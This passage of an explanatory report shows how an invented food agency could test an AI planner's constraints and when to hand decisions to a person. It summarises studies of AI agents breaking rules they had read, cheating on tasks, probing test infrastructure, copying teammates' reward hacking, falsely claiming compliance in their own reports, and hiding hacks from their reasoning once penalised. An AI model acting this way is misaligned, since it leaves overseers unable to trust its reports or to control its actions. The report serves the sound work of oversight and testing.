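*G* is the improvement from the latest round of searching, and μ is the chance that the next criterion proposed is new. If the latest round raised the AUC by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, the first part is 0.001. The first part assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria early. The second part allows for exceptions, where *s* is the number of valuable criteria that break this pattern and *v* is the most that any one of them could add.

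The researchers use only the first part for the limits they report. They use the second part to work out how valuable a single missed criterion would have to be to close the gap. The first part held at all 30 points where they checked it, but those checks concerned the overall improvement in prediction.

Protection work depends on catching the exceptions. Suppose the officer's cue about the missing tea sellers matters for only one plan in 1,000. Adding it would barely change the AUC, even if it prevented an assault every time it applied, because the AUC doesn't weight mistakes by how badly they hurt people. A search could therefore appear complete by this measure and still miss the criterion the officer cares about most.

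### When criteria help less than examples

Written criteria can even make a model worse at predicting an expert's verdicts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how nine experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

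One method edited the model using a few of each expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. Average accuracy was about 29%, compared with 16% for the unedited model. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the average to about 26%, with accuracy falling for seven of the nine experts, rising for one and staying the same for one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's scored examples reached about 33%.

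The experts wrote down their criteria after they had scored the proposals, so they may have invented plausible reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. Or the small model may have used the extra text poorly. The study gives the agency a good reason to test an officer's criteria, though it doesn't show that a current leading model would do worse with them. The engineer can hide some of the officer's past verdicts and check whether a judge with the rubric predicts the hidden verdicts better than one without it.

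A rubric that passes this test can still fail later, because training changes the answers that the judge has to rate. The model gradually learns to give answers that the judge rates highly but the expert would not, a problem called *over-optimization*. Ye and Benton (2026) tried to correct this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained a model against an inexpensive judge and occasionally updated the judge using new expert comments on the model's latest answers. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert.

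The tests used short stories by a small model, Qwen3-8B, and plans for AI safety experiments by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Success was measured as a share of the improvement that the model achieved when the expert scored every answer.

| How the judge learned from the expert | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics drawn from the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
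| Fine-tuning on the expert's comments and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics helped with the stories, but for the experiment plans a judge with a rubric did no better than one with its original instructions. In both cases, rewriting the rubric after the first round helped little further. In the story experiments, a judge trained on the expert's scores alone failed sooner than one trained on her full comments. The officer should therefore explain her verdicts, even though her explanations may be incomplete.

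Even a reduced number of judgments can be a lot of work for a person. The story rubrics used about 3,000, which would take a protection officer 250 hours at five minutes each. She could save time by judging only the plans the agency might use, but then she would see few of the strange plans that training can produce.

### Whether a list of prohibitions can be complete

Experts may be able to list everything they reject, even if nobody can list everything people want. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that preferences depend on too many interacting details for any list to capture, whereas errors are separate and can be checked one at a time. Each new prohibition rules out some answers without readmitting any that were already excluded. After enough prohibitions, Cheng argues, almost any remaining answer will be acceptable. As support, Cheng cites earlier research in which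 models improved at mathematics when training only penalized wrong answers.

The argument fits much of what a protection officer knows. She can often say that a site is unacceptable without being able to describe the ideal one, and a single assault refutes the claim that a road is safe. But ruling out options doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones safe, because the planner can still save money at the expense of anything missing from the list. The agency also has no correct answer to check against for a road nobody has used, whereas in mathematics every attempt can be checked.

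Prohibitions can also conflict. "Don't send families past armed men" and "don't leave an eligible household without food" may together rule out every plan. Some prohibitions depend on context, since help with a farewell letter is harmless for someone changing jobs but dangerous for someone planning suicide. Some harm comes from doing too little, as when the models in *DistressBench* recognized a crisis but didn't name the right service. The agency could forbid that omission, but it would first have to know the right action.

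Cheng accepts that this approach may not suit helpfulness, creativity and tone, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. But the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about safety.

Even with a complete list, people would still have to decide what its words mean. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom *discretion* and studied it in two collections of human judgements about which of two answers was safer or better. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to each pair of answers. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, annotators chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in one collection and 14.4% in the other. When principles conflicted, annotators usually put rejecting cruelty above being helpful, but they treated no principle as absolute.

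The figures show how much the verdicts that developers use in training can differ from a written list of principles. They don't show that the annotators disobeyed instructions, because the annotators had never seen these 21 principles. The figures may also include GPT-4o's mistakes.

The models didn't reliably adopt the annotators' priorities either. For the first collection, Buyl and colleagues counted how often two judges ranked a pair of principles in opposite orders. The reward models they trained on the human verdicts differed from the annotators on 14% to 21% of pairs. Two language models trained with those reward models differed on 44% and 71%, and were no closer to the annotators than before the training. The researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between answers, so the models might have followed different priorities when writing their own.

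Food-safety inspection offers better evidence on how people apply written rules. Spangher and colleagues cite research by Daniel Ho, one of their co-authors, in which inspectors using the same code disagreed about identical conditions 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. The food agency could have two officers separately apply its rubric to the same 20 plans, then discuss every plan they disagree on before a judge model is trained on their verdicts.

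## Testing whether a system keeps to a constraint, and when a person should decide

Once the invented food agency has given its planner a constraint, such as "No site whose only route passes armed men", someone has to check that the planner keeps to it. If a test plan sends families past the checkpoint anyway, any of three failures could be the cause, and each needs a different repair.

| What went wrong | In the invented planner | How the engineer can tell | Repair |
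|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the constraint | The planner has no rule about armed men | No instruction, document or check mentions them | Ask the people who know the road |
| The constraint misses the case | The map shows a second route, but it floods every August | The plan satisfies the wording, and the protection officer still rejects it | Reword the constraint or add the missing data |
| The planner broke the constraint | The planner marks the flooded route as open to get a cheap site accepted | The log shows that the planner had read the rule | Block such plans with separate software, or retrain or replace the model |

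When a system misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether it broke a rule or the rule had a gap. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. Some models may have ignored the rules, while others may have found methods the list didn't cover.

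*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in computing tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them. This gives a cleaner way to tell whether a model needs broader rules, because it avoids only the shortcuts its instructions name, or something stronger than a rule, because it takes a shortcut even when the instructions name it.

### How much a clean record proves

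If the planner breaks the constraint with probability *p* on each plan, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A hundred trials without a violation therefore can't rule out a violation rate of 3%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000, the agency needs about 6,000 trials without a violation. If one violation occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the agency needs about 9,500 trials with only that one violation. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, an agency that makes 200 plans a week would still break the constraint about five times a year.

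The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in Li and colleagues' 80 runs, which would give an upper bound of 3.75% if the runs were independent. But they were two versions each of 40 scenarios, and a model that behaves well in one version will probably behave well in the other. Li and colleagues therefore counted 40 scenarios and, with a slightly stricter formula, got an upper bound of 8.81%.

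Agents that work together are even less independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the food agency ran one planner per district and let the planners read each other's work, thousands of clean trials with a single planner would be poor evidence of how the group would behave.

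A record can also look clean because violations were missed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar warning about its own counts. If a monitor catches 80% of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and the agency needs about 7,500 clean trials instead of 6,000.

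### Tests built from real incidents

Most random trials don't test the constraint. Suppose the cheapest site lies behind armed men in one plan out of 100. Only about 60 of 6,000 random trials then test the constraint, and even if the system never violates it, the violation rate in those situations could still be as high as 5%. If the engineer instead builds 300 varied tests in which the cheapest site lies behind armed men, and the system passes them all, that upper bound falls to 1% with a twentieth of the trials.

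The officer's interviews are a good source of such tests because they record what she knew, when she knew it and what a newcomer would have missed. The engineer could give the planner a note that women have begun walking one stretch of road in groups, and offer it a cheap site at the school. A second version of the test would add that the tea sellers are at a funeral and that the officer has found nothing wrong. Without it, a planner that rejected every site would pass.

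Before anyone writes a constraint, the agency should set aside some incidents for testing, such as ten chosen at random from 40, keeping all versions of an incident together. A planner that passes tests based on the other 30 but fails on these ten probably has constraints that fit only familiar cases. Once the engineer has used a held-back incident to improve the planner, that incident is no longer an independent test, so the agency needs a steady supply of new ones. Public collections can provide ideas. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which a language model rated 121 severe. Nobody has verified the reports, so they can't show how common each problem is.

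Incident-based tests deliberately include more danger than ordinary work does, so a planner's failure rate on them isn't its failure rate in use. They can't cover a danger that nobody has described or one that the officer has kept secret to protect someone. Forty incidents with many small variations are much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate incidents, for the same reason that Li and colleagues counted scenarios and not runs.

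A good result also may not carry over to another setting. Li and colleagues gave models two nearly identical jobs that involved checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing an application to renew a grant. Newer models weren't reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 broke constraints in 6.3% of runs and its successor GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, so the agency should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

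### Rules that agents read and then broke

Some of the clearest evidence that agents break rules they have read comes from simulated office work. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 scenarios in which an agent couldn't fully reach its goal without breaking a rule. They put the rule either in an internal document or in the user's instruction. They ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to complete the work and up to six automatic reminders to keep going. The table shows how often 12 models broke the rule.

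| Where the agent found the rule | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

When agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, the rule had already appeared in what they read in 98.3% of cases. In a smaller sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 87. One agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It noted that an exception procedure was for payments that a bank had returned, then used it to release the money. When the user stated the rule directly, the same model didn't pay, even after six reminders.

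The food agency should therefore put its constraints in the planner's instructions, not only in a manual. Even then, a violation rate of 8.5% is far too high for a constraint that protects people from assault, so separate software should remove forbidden sites before the planner can choose them. Lee and colleagues tested only open models with one software framework. Under pressure, individual models broke rules given in documents in 1.0% to 89.7% of tasks, so the agency can't use the averages to predict how a particular planner would behave.

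Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check. In a sample of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, agents disclosed the violation in 67 final reports and falsely claimed compliance in 60. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five of the leading models in AISI's cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterwards they called this wrong less than half the time. The Decoder, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

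Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. An agency can therefore greatly reduce its risk by choosing its model carefully.

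But a model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, assuming the 25 were a random sample of an agent's work. The score also doesn't distinguish between agents that broke a rule and agents that were never given one. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using, and which failure this was depends on the agent's instructions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to interpret.

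### When a penalty hides the harm

If developers penalize a model for writing out plans to break rules, it may keep breaking them and mention it less often. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to *reward hacking* (passing a check while defeating its purpose) became 61% less frequent over the run. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

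Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

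The food agency could make the same mistake without a language model. If it lowers managers' appraisals for each incident they report, they will probably report fewer, and a planner penalized for reported assaults will then treat those managers' roads as safer. Penalizing the visible signs of harm can therefore hide it without reducing it. The agency should keep at least one measure, such as a neighbourhood survey, that affects neither the planner's reward nor the managers' appraisals. It should also avoid penalizing the planner's reasoning so that the engineer can still learn from it.

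### Handing over to a person

In the tasks that Lee and colleagues designed, everyone who could approve an exception was away, and the agents had no way to send them a request. A real agency can instead make human approval a side constraint, so that under certain conditions the planner must not issue a plan until a named person has approved it. A penalty for failing to ask would be too weak, because the planner could accept the penalty to avoid the delay.

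The constraint also needs a default for when nobody answers. Silence shouldn't count as approval, but cancelling a distribution can leave people hungry. The planner could reuse the last approved site if somebody has assessed the road to it within the past week, and otherwise alert a second person.

Handing a decision to a person helps only if that person can recognize the system's mistakes. Staff on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault made some of the scores wrong, which gave researchers a rare chance to study whether people recognize such mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the ones the tool should have shown.

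Staff investigated almost 60% of the calls whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, but about 30% of the other calls in that range. The investigations supported their judgment, as more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool's strongest warning required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to skip it. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this warning and 57% of the cases that got it by mistake.

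De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff had information besides the score. They heard the calls and could open the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned to decide without a score, so people hired after the tool arrived might do worse. The researchers couldn't test these explanations, and they judged most errors against the tool's own corrected score, which could also be wrong. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), which covers such tools across the US child welfare system, found that the tools' predictors differed considerably from those that child welfare researchers consider important. A worker who departs from a score may therefore be considering something the tool leaves out.

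But people can also override a tool for bad reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They found no such difference in how hotline staff in Allegheny County followed the tool. The food agency should record which districts and groups its overrides affect, so it can check whether the officer is rejecting sites in some villages for reasons unrelated to danger.

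The officer needs the same advantages as the hotline staff. She should be able to call the women's committee and see the original road reports, because a summary written by the planner might contain the mistake she is supposed to catch. She should also choose some sites without the planner's help, to stay in practice.

### What should trigger a handover

Telling the planner to ask whenever it is unsure isn't enough, because it may not notice that it is missing something. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, show this problem in coding agents working on projects with unwritten conventions. In one task, the agent had all the source code its work depended on. Its program ran without an error but failed every test, partly because the agent hadn't registered a component in a shared directory that other parts of the project used. Nothing in the agent's reasoning suggested that it had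 noticed a gap, and it never looked for the missing information.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by attaching each piece of knowledge to the code it concerned and showing it to the agent whenever the agent worked on that code. Their system solved 16.7% more tasks than the best alternative. The food agency could attach the officer's notes to roads in the same way. When the planner considered the school road, separate software would retrieve the note and, if necessary, stop the plan until the officer had seen it.

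The planner's own doubts can still be a reason to hand over, but most triggers should be conditions that other software or people can check:

- Nobody has assessed the road in the past week, or the agency has never used the site.
- The officer, a driver or the women's committee has marked the road, with or without giving a reason.
- No plan meets every constraint.
- The plan relies on an exception, or on data that the planner itself has changed.
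- A formula fitted to the officer's past verdicts disagrees with the judge that applies her rubric.

Each new trigger takes up some of the officer's time. Suppose the planner makes 200 plans a week, two of them dangerous, and the officer has five hours to review plans. The table compares two sets of triggers, using invented figures.

| | Narrow triggers | Broad triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Plans she reviews each week | 20 | 100 |
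| Share of dangerous plans that reach her | 90% | 99% |
| Time for each plan | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Share of those dangers she recognizes | 80% | 40% |
| Share of all dangerous plans she stops | 72% | 40% |

The broad triggers send her nearly every dangerous plan, but she stops fewer of them because she has to hurry. The real figures could differ, but De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice.

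The agency can measure how well she recognizes dangers by adding a few fictitious plans with known dangers to her queue and removing them before anyone acts on them. If she starts missing these, the agency should give her more time, hire a second officer or drop the triggers that are least useful. It shouldn't drop a trigger just because most of its alarms are false, since preventing one assault in every 50 reviews is well worth the 12 hours she spends on them.

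The agency also has to decide who can overrule whom. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to dismiss the tool's strongest warnings but not to act on them. The agency could similarly let the officer reject a site alone but require two people to approve a site despite a warning. At least one of the two would have no responsibility for the delivery budget.
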